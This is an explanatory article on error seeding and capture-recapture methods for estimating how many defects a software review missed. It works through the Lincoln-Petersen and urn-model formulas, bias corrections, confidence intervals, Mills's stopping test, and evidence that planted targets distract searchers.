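# Error seeding and capture-recapture: estimating the defects that software review misses

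## Why the number of defects found does not show how many were missed

Error seeding and capture-recapture are two statistical methods for estimating how many defects a software review has missed. A defect is a mistake in code, or in a document that describes the software, whether or not anyone has noticed it. The number of defects a review finds is a poor guide to the number it missed, because a review can find the same number whether that is nearly all of the defects or a small fraction of them. For example, a review that finds 20 defects has missed 2 if the code contained 22, but 80 if it contained 100.

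An inspection is a formal review in which several people examine the same document or code, usually alone at first and then together in a meeting. Fagan described design and code inspections in the *IBM Systems Journal* in 1976 and argued for catching errors early because rework costs more the later it happens. Modern code review is less formal: a programmer proposes a change, one or two colleagues read it on screen and comment, and the change joins the shared code once they approve it. Increasingly, one of the readers is an AI system, so "reviewer" here means any person or program that reads the work to find defects. The term in older papers is "inspector".

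How well a review works depends on its detection probabilities, each of which is the chance that a given reviewer finds a given defect in one review. These probabilities vary with both the reviewer and the defect. Almost any reviewer will notice a misspelled message on the screen, but nearly everyone may miss a fault that appears only when two operations overlap in time. A review's catch rate is the share of a set of defects that it found, so finding 20 defects is a catch rate of 91 percent if there were 22 and 20 percent if there were 100. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, call this share "effectiveness" and note that it varies widely between inspections.

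The difficulty fits on one line:

defects found = catch rate × total number of defects

A review shows how many defects were found, but not how many there were in total or what fraction the reviewers caught. If they found 20, the total could be any number from 20 up, depending on the catch rate. Counting more carefully doesn't help, because the missing information is about defects nobody has seen. A second set of defects, of known size, would let reviewers measure the catch rate directly. Error seeding and capture-recapture are two ways to get such a set.

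### The estimate from wildlife research

Biologists had the same problem with animals. Nobody can count every fish in a lake, and the size of one day's catch depends on the fishing as much as on the fish. Their solution is to catch twice. On the first day they catch *n*₁ animals, mark them and let them go. Once the marked animals have had time to mix with the others, the biologists catch *n*₂ animals and count how many of these carry a mark; call that number *m*. If marks are as common in the second catch as in the whole population of *N* animals, then

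*m* / *n*₂ = *n*₁ / *N*

and therefore

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

The Lincoln-Petersen estimate of the total is the size of the first catch times the size of the second, divided by the number caught twice. If biologists mark 50 fish, then catch 40 and find that 10 of them are marked, they estimate the population at 50 × 40 / 10 = 200.

The same estimate can be calculated from the catch rate, which is an easier way to think about it for software. The marked fish are a set of known size, and the second day's fishing caught 10 of those 50, or one in five. If it caught one in five of all the fish, then the 40 in the net are a fifth of the population, which is again 200.

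### Two ways to mark a defect

*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report that the Polytechnic Institute of New York wrote for the US Air Force, explains how to apply the method to programs. One way is to use known errors as the marks. Someone inserts these seeded errors into the program without telling the reviewer how many there are or where they are. The defects that arose in ordinary development are called real defects, or "indigenous" ones in older papers. The share of seeded errors that the reviewer finds estimates the share of real defects found.

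Capture-recapture does not require planting defects. Two or more people review the same program independently, and each lists the defects they find. With two reviewers, one list corresponds to the first day's catch and the other to the second, so a defect on both lists is like a marked animal caught again. A large overlap suggests a small total, because reviewers who keep finding the same defects have probably found most of those they are able to find.

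The report gives the example of a program that contains 100 errors, though the two people debugging it don't know this. The first debugger finds 20 errors. The second finds 25, including 6 that the first also found. The estimated total is 20 × 25 / 6, or about 83. Suppose instead that the program had 80 real errors and 20 seeded ones, and a single debugger found 25 errors, 6 of them seeded. The same calculation gives a total of about 83, but this includes the 20 seeded errors, so the estimate for the real ones is about 63. If seeded and real errors are equally easy to find, the two procedures are statistically the same.

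In both versions the estimate was 17 too low. The overlap is a whole number, so the estimate moves in jumps, and this was the closest it could come without being exactly right. An overlap of 5 would have given exactly 100, and 4 would have given 125. With lists this short, one more or one fewer shared defect changes the estimate by 17 or 25.

A little algebra shows what the two-reviewer version takes for granted. Say that the first reviewer finds each defect with probability *p*₁ and the second with probability *p*₂. On average their lists will have *p*₁*N* and *p*₂*N* entries. If finding a defect is for each of them a separate matter from whether the other found it, the overlap will average *p*₁*p*₂*N*. Multiply the two lists, divide by the overlap, and both probabilities cancel:

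(*p*₁*N* × *p*₂*N*) / (*p*₁*p*₂*N*) = *N*

So the reviewers need not be equally good, and in theory a novice and an expert can make a usable pair. But their probabilities of finding a defect cancel out only if each reviewer's probability is the same for all defects and the two work independently.

Briand and colleagues examine each assumption. Biologists must account for animals that are born, die or leave between the two catches, but reviewers who read the same version of a document face the same defects, so this is less of a problem for them. The debuggers in the 1977 report corrected errors as they went. A correction can introduce a new error, but the report assumes that this doesn't happen. Briand and colleagues consider equal detection probability the assumption most in need of attention, since some defects are easier to find than others. Such differences, called heterogeneity, tend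 to make the estimate too low because both reviewers find the easy defects, which increases the overlap, while the hard defects barely enter the calculation.

Dependence between two reviewers' finds can make the estimate too low or too high. If one reviewer reads the other's comments before starting, as modern code review tools usually allow, the overlap may grow regardless of how many defects there are, which makes the estimate too low. If the two search in quite different ways, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high. The 1977 report compares this second case to two people fishing in different waters. Models for more than two reviewers are meant to correct for some of this dependence.

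Seeding does not require a second reviewer, but it assumes that the seeded errors are representative, meaning that their average detection probability equals that of the real defects in the same review. If the seeded errors are easier to find, their catch rate overstates the share of real defects that the review found.

### How the idea reached software

Planted errors came into programming as a way to keep people alert. In *The Psychology of Computer Programming*, Gerald Weinberg (1971) proposed "bebugging", in which a system would put random errors into a program under test, record where they were and hide that record from the programmer. He took the idea from radar surveillance, where an operator may watch a screen for eight hours for something as rare as an unidentified aircraft. Tests had shown that operators stay attentive only if artificial targets appear now and then. Because the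 system controlled those targets, it could also measure each operator's performance.

Weinberg wanted to train, motivate and evaluate programmers. He expected that knowing someone else had put errors in the program would strongly motivate them to look for those errors. He noted that the rate of finding known errors could be used to estimate the rate of finding unknown ones, but he did not use this catch rate to estimate how many defects remained. He also conceded that programmers cannot imitate a real bug as well as a radar system can imitate a real aircraft, and error seeding has had this weakness ever since.

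In 1972 Harlan Mills of IBM proposed seeding errors and calculating from the results how many real ones were left. Farr (1983), in *A Survey of Software Reliability Modeling and Estimation*, written for the US Navy, credits Mills with proposing the approach first and traces the methods back to animal tagging. M. Hyman suggested an alternative called "tagging", which uses the errors one debugger finds in place of planted ones. According to the 1977 report, Mills and Hyman both made their suggestions in internal memos, which may be why later writers differ over the credit. Farr attributes the two-team procedure to Rudner. He also describes a variant by Basin that works with statements instead of defects. The procedure is to put errors into randomly chosen statements of a program, test another random selection of statements, and count the errors found.

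These early proposals mostly involved people testing and debugging programs, and a second independent search was expensive. Farr observed that few organisations could afford duplicate testing teams, and that when a schedule slipped, checking was usually cut short. Inspections differ because several people read the same document anyway. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Petersson, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) dates the method's introduction to inspections to 1992. That year, Eick, Loader and colleagues applied it to design inspections in *Estimating Software Fault Content Before Coding* (1992), when there was no program to run and reading was the main way to find defects.

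### Deciding whether to review again

The estimate is mainly useful for deciding whether the work can go on to the next stage or needs another review. Briand and colleagues describe the other ways of making this decision.

The simplest way to estimate how many defects an inspection missed is to ask the people who did it. An earlier study by El Emam and colleagues found that reviewers' estimates of their own effectiveness had a median relative error of zero. Relative error is the estimated figure minus the true one, divided by the true one, so a negative value means an underestimate. A median of zero means that the estimates were too high about as often as too low. This is encouraging about reviewers as a group, but any single estimate could still be wrong. Briand and colleagues caution that a decision based only on judgement is hard for anyone else to check.

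Many teams prefer to compare the count with past counts. If inspections of similar documents usually find about 20 defects, a much higher count suggests a bad document, and a much lower count suggests a bad inspection. Either is a reason to inspect again. A related rule sets upper and lower limits on the number of defects found per page or line.

Such rules run straight into the equation above. Take a team whose average is 20:

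| Defects in the document | Catch rate | Defects found | What the rule suggests | Defects still there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 91% | 20 | Normal, let it pass | 2 |
| 100 | 20% | 20 | Normal, let it pass | 80 |
| 5 | 100% | 5 | Poor inspection, repeat it | 0 |

In the second row, a poor inspection of a poor document produces an acceptable count, and the team unknowingly passes on 80 defects. In the third, the team inspects a document a second time when there is nothing left to find. A low count can come from a clean document or from careless reading, and no threshold on the count can separate the two. Briand and colleagues point out that past averages are reliable only where defect density is roughly constant from one document to the next. A team with such uniform documents would have little need for the rule. Inspectors are also tempted to stop once they have found a passing number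 of defects. Finally, all such rules need records of past inspections, which a team may not have.

Estimating the total does not require such a history. The two debuggers in the 1977 report found 20 + 25 − 6 = 39 different defects between them. With an estimated total of 83, about 44 defects were left and their joint catch rate was 47 percent. In fact 61 were left and the rate was 39 percent, so the estimate overstated how well they had done. If the rule had required a catch rate of at least 70 percent, this would not have changed the decision. Overlaps of 4, 5 and 6 defects give estimated joint catch rates of 33, 40 and 47 percent, and the program would be sent back in all three cases. If the rule had required only 45 percent, the program would have passed with an overlap of 6 but not with an overlap of 5.

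## How planted errors give an estimate

Estimating missed defects by error seeding takes four steps:

1. Someone other than the reviewer plants *S* errors in the code and records where each one is.
2. The reviewer reads the code without knowing how many errors are seeded or where they are.
3. Someone with the record sorts the reviewer's finds into *s* seeded errors and *n* real defects, leaving out false alarms.
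4. The reviewer caught *s* / *S* of the seeded errors. If they caught the same share of the real defects, dividing *n* by that share gives the real total.

In symbols:

total real defects = *n* × *S* / *s*

real defects missed = *n* × (*S* − *s*) / *s*

Cameron (2013), in *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, a set of university lecture notes, gives an example. A team plants 100 errors, and testers find 73 of them along with 219 real defects. The estimated total is 219 × 100 / 73 = 300 real defects, of which the testers missed 81. The code also still contains 27 seeded errors, which the team has to remove before release. This is another reason to keep a good record in step 1.

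*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, the 1977 report, gives a seeding example in which the estimate is too low. The reviewer found 6 of the 20 seeded errors and 19 of the 80 real defects, which gives an estimated total of about 63 real defects. The second formula estimates that 19 × 14 / 6, or about 44, were missed, but the reviewer actually missed 61. They caught 30 percent of the seeded errors but only 24 percent of the real defects, even though the example makes both kinds equally easy to find. The difference is due entirely to chance, and most of the report is about how large such differences are likely to be.

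### The urn model

The report's simplest model assumes that every error in the program, seeded or real, is equally likely to turn up. Its comparison is with an urn of balls that differ only in colour. The *S* seeded errors are red balls and the *R* real defects are white ones. A blindfolded person takes out a handful, and the number of red balls in the handful corresponds to the number of seeded errors in the reviewer's list. The probability of getting exactly *s* red balls and *n* white ones is

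P(*s*) = C(*S*, *s*) × C(*R*, *n*) / C(*S* + *R*, *s* + *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The top of the fraction counts the handfuls with the right mix of colours, and the bottom counts all handfuls of that size. Statisticians call this the hypergeometric distribution.

The model fixes the number of errors found, here 25, but it also applies to a review that ends when time runs out. If reviewers have the same chance of finding each error, independently of the others, then among all reviews that end with 25 errors found, every set of 25 is equally likely.

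If a program contains 20 seeded errors and 80 real defects, a reviewer who finds 25 of them will catch 5 seeded errors on average. The table shows how often each result occurs under the model and the estimate the formula gives for it. The last column uses a corrected formula, explained below.

| Seeded errors caught | How often | Real defects found | Really missed | Estimate of missed | Corrected estimate |
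|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 23 | 57 | 207 | 138 |
| 3 | 13% | 22 | 58 | 125 | 94 |
| 4 | 20% | 21 | 59 | 84 | 67 |
| 5 | 23% | 20 | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| 6 | 19% | 19 | 61 | 44 | 38 |
| 7 | 11% | 18 | 62 | 33 | 29 |
| 8 | 5% | 17 | 63 | 26 | 23 |

Even with perfectly representative seeds, the estimate in the fifth column falls from 207 to 26 down the table, while the number of defects actually missed hardly changes. The reviewer catches 4, 5 or 6 seeded errors about 61 percent of the time, and the estimate then ranges from 84 down to 44. In about one review in five, the reviewer catches 3 or fewer and the estimate is at least 125 missed defects. In about another one in five, the reviewer catches 7 or more and the estimate is 33 or fewer.

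The jumps from one row to the next, which the 1977 report calls "integer error", shrink as the error counts grow. If 1,000 of a program's 10,000 errors were seeded and a review found 1,000 errors in all, the estimated total would be 10,000 if 100 of the errors found were seeded and 10,101 if 99 were, a difference of 1 percent. In the example above, finding four seeded defects instead of the expected five adds 24 to the estimate of missed defects.

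### Why the simple formula is too high on average

One seeded find more than the expected five lowers the estimate by only 16. The formula divides by the number of seeded errors caught, so bad luck raises the estimate by more than equally good luck lowers it. The errors don't cancel out over many reviews, and the average comes out too high. For the example, weighting every possible result by its probability gives an average estimate of 99 real defects, when there are 80. (If the reviewer catches no seeded errors, the formula has no answer, since it would have to divide by zero. The 1977 report counts that result as half an error, and so does this average.)

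The report gives a corrected formula for the total, seeded errors included:

(*S* + 1) × (*n* + *s* + 1) / (*s* + 1) − 1

For the worked example this is 21 × 26 / 7 − 1 = 77. Taking away the 20 seeded errors leaves 57 real defects. The formula looks arbitrary, but if one subtracts the seeded errors and the real defects already found, most of it disappears:

real defects missed = *n* × (*S* − *s*) / (*s* + 1)

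The corrected formula adds one to the divisor of the simple formula, giving 19 × 14 / 7 = 38 missed defects. Averaged over all possible results, the corrected estimate of the total number of real defects is within 0.1 of the true 80.

In this review, though, the correction made the estimate less accurate. The true figure was 80, the simple formula gave 63, and the corrected one gives 57. The correction lowers the estimate, or leaves it unchanged if nothing was missed. It helps most when the reviewer happens to catch few seeded errors, because the simple formula then overshoots badly. It makes the estimate worse when the reviewer happens to catch many. Nobody can tell from a single review which has happened.

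Removing the bias leaves most of the uncertainty. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* works through a larger case in which a review finds 60 of 270 errors. In a seeding test, the 270 could be 60 seeded errors and 210 real defects. The simple formula gives 284 on average and the corrected one gives 270, but the typical error of one estimate (the square root of its average squared distance from the truth) falls only from about 67 to 60. The paper recommends the corrected formula when the total is above about 50. Below that, the simple formula has a larger bias but a smaller typical error, and the paper advises checking both before choosing.

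### Confidence intervals

Since a single estimate can be so far off, a range is more useful. The report's method tries different totals. For each possible total, the urn model gives the range of seeded finds that would occur in 90 percent of reviews. The total stays in the interval if that range includes the number of seeded errors the reviewer caught. If the model is right, intervals made this way should contain the true total about 90 percent of the time.

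The report simplifies the calculation by replacing the urn probabilities with a normal curve, so that the ends of the interval are two solutions of a cubic equation. Its example has two lists of 25, which for seeding means 25 planted errors and 25 errors found. If 4 of the errors found were planted, the estimated total is 156, with a 90 percent interval from 88 to 328. If 7 were planted, the estimate is 89 and the interval runs from 62 to 148. A 50 percent interval in the first case is narrower, from 121 to 209, but such an interval misses the true total half the time.

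The same equation gives 36 to 126 real defects for the main example, where the 25 finds include 6 of the 20 seeded errors. The normal curve is only a rough approximation when the counts are this small. Calculating the limits directly from the urn probabilities, with 5 percent allowed on each side, gives 34 to 150. The approximation therefore errs mainly by setting the upper limit too low, which is the more dangerous error because it understates how many defects the review may have missed.

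A team can still use an interval from 34 to 150 to decide whether to review again. The reviewer found 19 real defects, which is 56 percent of 34 and 13 percent of 150. A team that requires a catch rate of at least 70 percent would therefore review again, but the interval is too wide for a team that requires 50 percent to decide.

The interval is much narrower in Cameron's example, where the testers caught 73 seeded errors instead of 6. The report's equation gives an interval of about 271 to 341 real defects, around an estimate of 300.

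Having several people review the same seeded program also improves the estimate. In the report's case with 270 errors, averaging three independent results cuts the typical error of the corrected estimate from 60 to about 35. With the simple formula, averaging three estimates does not reduce the bias, and the expected result stays at 284 instead of 270. Averaging the three counts of seeded errors found and then applying the formula once lowers it to 274. Several reviewers also give a narrower interval. If three reviewers each find 25 errors, including 4, 11 and 6 of the 25 seeded ones, they have caught 7 seeded errors on average, which gives an interval from 70 to 120, compared with 62 to 148 for one reviewer who caught 7.

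### Choosing how many errors to plant

The 1977 report also reverses the calculation, so that a team can choose the precision it wants before it starts. The team first guesses the total number of errors from the program's length, how much it has already been debugged, and experience with similar programs. Suppose the guess is 150, including the seeded errors, and the team would accept a typical error of 30, or 20 percent, in the estimate. According to the report's charts, the team then needs a review that can be expected to catch about 13.3 seeded errors.

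The expected number of seeded finds is the number of errors planted times the total number of finds, divided by the total number of errors. For 13.3 expected seeded finds and 150 total errors, the number planted times the number of finds must be about 13.3 × 150 = 2,000. The team would do about equally well planting 40 errors and reviewing until it has found 50, or planting 50 and stopping at 40 finds. Less equal numbers, such as planting 20 and finding 100, give a somewhat smaller estimation error but take much longer.

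Error seeding works better on large programs than on small ones. In a program with 3,000 errors, including planted ones, getting an expected 13.3 seeded finds takes 200 planted errors and 200 finds, each a fifteenth of the total. With only 30 errors in total, it takes 20 planted errors and 20 finds, which means planting two errors for every real defect and running a review that catches two thirds of all errors. A small program needs fewer expected seeded finds for the same relative precision, but the method is still poorly suited to short code with a handful of defects. Planting more errors helps measure the catch rate, but a precise rate is of limited use when there are only three real finds to divide by it.

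The plan also depends on the initial guess of 150 errors. If the program contained 340 instead, 50 finds would include only about 6 of the 40 seeded errors, and the estimate would be nearly as vague as in the main example. An obvious remedy is to continue the review until reviewers have found enough seeded errors.

That changes the estimate, because the last find is now always a seeded error. Suppose a reviewer decides in advance to stop at the sixth of 20 seeded errors and has found 19 real defects by then, the same finds as before. Under the urn model, each real defect has a 6 in 21 chance of turning up before the sixth seeded error, because the 20 seeded errors divide the order of discovery into 21 gaps, 6 of which come before the sixth error. The unbiased estimate is therefore 19 × 21 / 6, or 66.5, compared with 57 for a review planned to stop at 25 finds.

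The simple formula gives 63, which is the maximum likelihood estimate under both rules, meaning the total that makes the observed result most probable. The reason the reviewer stopped doesn't change this estimate, but it does affect the estimate's bias and confidence limits. Duran and Wiorkowski (1981), in *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content*, showed how to obtain correct confidence limits and maximum likelihood estimates for Mills's seeding method, both for tests of a fixed size and for sequential tests, in which the results determine when to stop.

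### Mills's stopping test

If the reviewer finds every seeded error, *S* − *s* is zero, so both the simple formula and the corrected one give an estimate of zero missed defects. They give the same estimate whether the reviewer found 100 out of 100 seeded errors or one out of one, although the second result is almost no evidence of how thorough the review was. The testing company QATestLab's *Estimation of Number of Errors. Mills Model. Part II* explains that Mills added a second part to his method to deal with this problem.

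The second part tests a claim that someone makes beforehand: the program contains at most *k* real defects. The reviewer works until they have found all *S* seeded errors. If they have found more than *k* real defects along the way, the claim is plainly false. If they have found *k* or fewer, the claim survives, and Mills attaches a confidence to it:

confidence = *S* / (*S* + *k* + 1)

With 10 seeded errors, the confidence in a claim that the program has no real defects is 10 / 11, or 91 percent. For a claim of at most 3 real defects, it is 10 / 14, or 71 percent.

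Textbooks print different versions of this formula, so here is its derivation. Suppose the claim is false by the smallest possible margin, so the program has *k* + 1 real defects. Suppose also that the reviewer continues after the test ends until all *S* + *k* + 1 errors have been found. Under the urn model, each error is equally likely to be found last. The last one is seeded with probability *S* / (*S* + *k* + 1), and in that case the reviewer finds all *k* + 1 real defects before the test ends, which shows that the claim is false. If the last one is a real defect, the test ends before the reviewer finds it and does not show that the claim is false.

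If the program has even more real defects, the claim is less likely to pass the test, so the formula gives the worst case. The derivation also rules out variants with a minus sign in front of *k*, which would give 10 / 8, or 125 percent, for 10 seeded errors and *k* = 3.

Confidence in this sense is the chance that the test would expose a false claim. It differs from the chance that the claim is true, which also depends on how common clean programs are. Suppose a team has 1,100 programs, of which 110 have no real defects and 990 have exactly one. The team plants 10 errors in each program and tests the claim that it has no real defects. All 110 clean programs pass. One in eleven of the other 990 also passes by luck, which adds 90. So 200 programs pass with "91 percent confidence", but only 110 of them, or 55 percent, are clean.

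In another respect the figure is too cautious, because it depends on the number *k* in the claim and ignores how many real defects the reviewer found. If the claim was at most 3 real defects, and the reviewer found all 10 seeded errors but no real defects, Mills's formula still gives 71 percent. Yet if the program had 4 real defects, the chance of finding all 10 seeded errors before any of them would be 1 in 1,001, so the result is far stronger evidence for the claim than 71 percent would indicate. Confidence limits calculated from the actual finds use this information.

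High confidence requires many seeded errors. QATestLab calculates that 4 seeded errors give 80 percent confidence in a claim of no real defects, 9 give 90 percent and 19 give 95 percent. A team would need 99 for 99 percent. Claims that allow a few defects require even more seeded errors for the same confidence. For example, 95 percent confidence that there are at most 3 defects takes 76 seeded errors, since 76 / 80 is 0.95.

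The reviewer must also find every seeded error, which, as QATestLab points out, may take very long or never happen. By the time the reviewer finds the last of 19 seeded errors, they will on average have found 95 percent of the real defects too. A reviewer who catches 30 percent of the errors in one reading has no realistic prospect of finishing the test. Stopping a little earlier is possible but lowers the confidence. With 10 seeded errors and a claim of no real defects, a single real defect would be equally likely to come in any of 11 places in the order of discovery, nine of which are before the ninth seeded error. A reviewer who plans to stop at the ninth therefore gets a confidence of 9/11, or 82 percent, instead of the 91 percent from finding all 10.

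Later studies differ on whether planting errors is worth the trouble as a way to decide when to stop searching. *A plant capture approach for achieving complete coverage of a population* (1995) compares two stopping rules for a search meant to find every member of a population, within a chosen probability of error. Planted members can usefully shorten the average search when the population is small. This favours seeding for code with few defects, provided the planted errors behave like the real ones.

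Isoda (1995), in *A criticism on the capture-and-recapture method for software reliability assurance*, reached the opposite conclusion for software testing. He objected that most papers on the method gave a single estimate from the proportional formula without considering its error, although a team can stop testing only when it is confident that few defects remain. He derived a confidence interval for the share of seeded errors and applied it in a simulated project. Testers had to find so many errors before they could stop that he judged the method impractical. Both results can hold, because a search can be shorter with planted members than without them and still take more time than a software team has.

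Isoda considered the method unusable in the last phase of testing because the defects left by then are the ones that earlier tests failed to find, and it is very difficult to seed enough equivalent errors. An interval around the estimate cannot correct for this problem.

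## What happens when planted errors are easier or harder to find than real ones

If planted errors are easier to find than real defects, the estimate is too low, and if they are harder to find, it is too high. The formula gives the size of the error. Suppose a program has *R* real defects, which the reviewer finds with an average probability of *p*, and *S* seeded errors, which the reviewer finds with an average probability of *q*. The reviewer can expect to find *pR* real defects and *qS* seeded errors, so the estimated total is roughly

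*pR* × *S* / (*qS*) = *R* × *p* / *q*

In other words, the estimate is off by the average detection probability of the real defects divided by that of the seeded errors. Take a program with 50 real defects and a reviewer who finds 40 percent of them, which is 20 found and 30 missed. With 20 planted errors, the results are:

| Chance of finding a planted error | Planted errors caught | Estimated real defects | Estimated missed | Really missed |
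|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| 40% | 8 | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| 20% | 4 | 100 | 80 | 30 |

In the top row, the estimated total is half the true total, but the estimated number missed is only a sixth of the true number. The gap between these two errors widens as reviews get better. If the reviewer finds 90 percent of the real defects and 95 percent of the planted ones, the estimated total is only slightly low, at 47 instead of 50, but the estimated number missed is about 2 instead of 5.

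When planted errors are easier to find than real defects, a longer review makes the estimate of missed defects too low by a larger factor. Suppose the code has 50 real defects and reviewers find planted errors at twice the rate of real ones throughout. The share of planted errors still in the code is then the square of the share of real defects still there. When half of the real defects are left, a quarter of the planted errors are, and the estimate is about 8 missed defects instead of 25, which is too low by a factor of 3. When a tenth of the real defects are left, a hundredth of the planted errors are, and the estimate is about half a defect instead of 5, which is too low by a factor of 11.

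Planting more errors doesn't help either, because it only narrows the interval around the wrong estimate. In Cameron's example, the interval ran from about 271 to 341 real defects. If the testers had a 60 percent chance of finding a real defect, instead of the 73 percent for planted errors, there were about 365 real defects, which is above the top of the interval.

### Only the average has to match

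Only the averages *p* and *q* enter the calculation, so planted errors need not resemble real ones, and some can be much harder to find than others. This is a weaker assumption than the one Pfleeger (1998) gives in *Software Quality*, that planted faults are of the same kind and complexity as the actual ones. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* reports that planted errors varied widely in difficulty, as real ones did. That variation alone would not spoil an estimate, but a difference between the averages would. Andrews (2005) concluded that errors planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones in software testing, which would make the estimate too high.

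Still, planted errors and real defects may have the same average detection rate for one reviewer but not for another. Suppose half the real defects are easy to find and half are hard, and a reviewer finds 70 percent of the easy ones and 10 percent of the hard ones, or 40 percent overall. If the planted errors are all of middling difficulty and this reviewer also finds 40 percent of them, the estimate is right on average. A more skilled reviewer might find 80 percent of the planted errors, 90 percent of the easy defects and 40 percent of the hard ones. This reviewer finds 65 percent of the real defects overall, so the estimate is 19 percent too low. If half the planted errors had been easy and half hard, the averages would have matched for both reviewers. Copying the mix of difficulty is therefore the natural way to make the averages match, even though the formula doesn't require it.

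A team can also correct the estimate if it knows how much easier or harder planted errors are to find than real ones. If planted errors are twice as likely to be found, doubling the estimate of 25 gives the true 50. Lloyd, Yip and Chan (1999), in *Estimating the Number of Faults*, note that estimators of this type work satisfactorily in testing if planted and real faults cause failures at rates with a known, constant ratio. But to know the ratio, someone must already have measured how hard real defects are to find.

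### Seeding by difficulty class

*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* has two models for errors of unequal difficulty. Both assume that people can tell at sight whether an error is, say, easy, medium or hard, and that all errors within a class are equally likely to turn up. In the report's second model, the team plants errors in each class and applies the usual formula to each class separately. Its example has 2,000 errors in all. If 500 of these are planted, the figures are:

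| Class | Planted | Planted found | Real | Real found | Estimate of real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 400 | 160 | 800 | 320 | 800 |
| Medium | 60 | 10 | 540 | 90 | 540 |
| Hard | 40 | 0 | 160 | 0 | none |
| All, ignoring classes | 500 | 170 | 1,500 | 410 | 1,206 |

Four fifths of the planted errors are easy, compared with just over half of the real defects. A team that ignored the classes would therefore estimate 1,206 real defects, about 20 percent too low. Estimating each class separately removes this bias for the easy and medium defects, but gives no estimate for the hard ones.

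For the hard class, the formula gives 0 × 40 / 0, which is undefined. The reviewer found none of the 40 hard planted errors, which suggests that they would find few hard defects however many there were. If so, they would be about as likely to find no real ones in a program with 160 as in a program with none. If the reviewer had found 20 of the 40 planted errors and still no real ones, that would have been good evidence that the program had few hard defects.

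The report's third model fills this gap by assuming that the team already knows what share of errors falls in each class. In the example, 60 percent of all errors, including the planted ones, are easy to find, 30 percent are medium and 10 percent are hard. The easy class has an estimated 1,200 errors, so the estimated total for the program is 1,200 / 0.6 = 2,000. The medium class gives the same total (600 / 0.3). Subtracting the 500 planted errors leaves 1,500 real defects, 160 of them hard to find.

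The figure of 160 hard real defects comes entirely from the assumed mix. If hard errors made up 25 percent of the total instead of 10, the same 1,800 easy and medium errors would imply a total of 2,400, including 560 hard real defects. A reviewer who can't find hard errors would report the same list in either case.

Chance also affects the estimates, because dividing the finds into classes leaves fewer in each. If the number of real errors found in each class stays the same but the reviewer catches 150 easy and 12 medium planted errors, instead of 160 and 10, the two classes give estimated totals of 2,133 and 1,667. Two more medium finds lowered the medium estimate by 333. The report calls small numbers a major difficulty and suggests spreading the work over time. The team estimates the number of errors in the easy classes after a brief test, then continues debugging with one person counting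 the finds in the other classes. Once hard errors turn up often enough, the team runs another test and adds the earlier count to the result.

If the team knows the mix in advance, it can also plant errors in the same proportions and skip the separate estimates. In the report's example, the team plants 60 easy, 30 medium and 10 hard errors, bringing the program's total to 2,000. The reviewer finds 580, including 24 easy and 5 medium planted ones, and the simple formula gives 580 × 100 / 29 = 2,000. The estimate is correct even though the reviewer found no hard errors, because hard errors make up the same share of the planted errors as of the real ones.

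It is less clear whether people can judge at sight how hard a defect is to find. Briand and colleagues cite a study in which inspectors often described defects as easy or hard to detect, but a defect may look easier once somebody has pointed it out. Repair time is a poor substitute for such judgments. Pfleeger cites a 1975 finding by Shooman and Bolsky that the hardest faults to find were not also the hardest to correct, and that testers overlooked many trivial ones until late. McConnell (1997), in *Gauging Software Readiness With Defect Tracking*, recommends planting errors across all of a product's functions and at every level of severity, from crashes to cosmetic faults. That gives a good spread, but severity is different from difficulty. A misspelled heading is easy to see, while an equally trivial misspelling in a rarely used error message may go unnoticed for years.

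### How planting changes the review

So far we have assumed that the chance of finding a real defect doesn't depend on what else is in the code, but planting errors may change that chance.

Reviewers who know about the planting may search harder, as Weinberg expected. If they search harder for both planted and real errors, *p* and *q* rise together and the estimate for that review remains sound. But the catch rate is then a poor guide to ordinary reviews, in which nobody has planted anything. A team that measures its reviewers once a year with planted errors could overestimate the share of errors they catch the rest of the time.

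Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted errors by their style, for example if the same colleague always plants them or if the errors don't fit the surrounding code. Suppose a reviewer finds 8 of 20 planted errors by careful reading and then spots 6 of the other 12 because they look artificial. In the example with 50 real defects, the estimate then drops from 50 to 29. How often reviewers can recognise planted errors this way is an open question.

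A reviewer who knows how many errors to expect may be tempted to stop after finding that many, just as with a passing number of defects. Briand and colleagues did not test whether inspectors stop early for this reason. Stopping early does not necessarily bias the estimate, because it lowers the chance of finding both planted and real errors, but it does make the review worse, which is one reason to keep the number secret.

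Experiments in radiology provide evidence that planted targets can make people miss real ones. *Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Berbaum and colleagues used chest X-rays that showed a real abnormality and added an artificial, more conspicuous nodule to half of them. Radiologists missed the real abnormality more often when the nodule was there. They did not spend significantly less time on those images, so they had not simply stopped looking after finding one abnormality. In a later experiment with CT scans, which consist of many slices, readers, most of them still in training, spent 9 seconds longer on the slices with the added nodule and 12 seconds less on the rest.

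Hollingworth and colleagues then tested 60 people without medical training, and a smaller group of radiologists, on a similar task. They looked for faint faces in pictures of forests, averaging 30 seconds per picture. Both groups found a well-camouflaged face less often when the picture also contained a more obvious one. The effect was largest in people who stopped searching soonest after their first find.

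Early stopping is probably only part of the explanation. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reviews the earlier experiments and finds mixed evidence for it. Finding one target also seems to prime people for similar targets and to take up attention and memory. In simulated baggage screening, for example, people missed fewer second targets when the two targets were alike. People also searched longer when they expected another target.

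If code reviewers behave in the same way, conspicuous planted errors make the estimate too low because they are easy to find, and they also draw attention away from real defects. Suppose reviewers catch 80 percent of the planted errors, and the distraction cuts their catch rate for the 50 real defects from 40 to 30 percent. They find 15 real defects and miss 35, but the estimate is 19 real defects with 4 missed. The size of the effect in code is uncertain, because these images mostly contained one or two targets, whereas a code reviewer usually expects to find several errors and keep reading. The experiments are still a good reason to plant many kinds of errors and avoid obvious ones.

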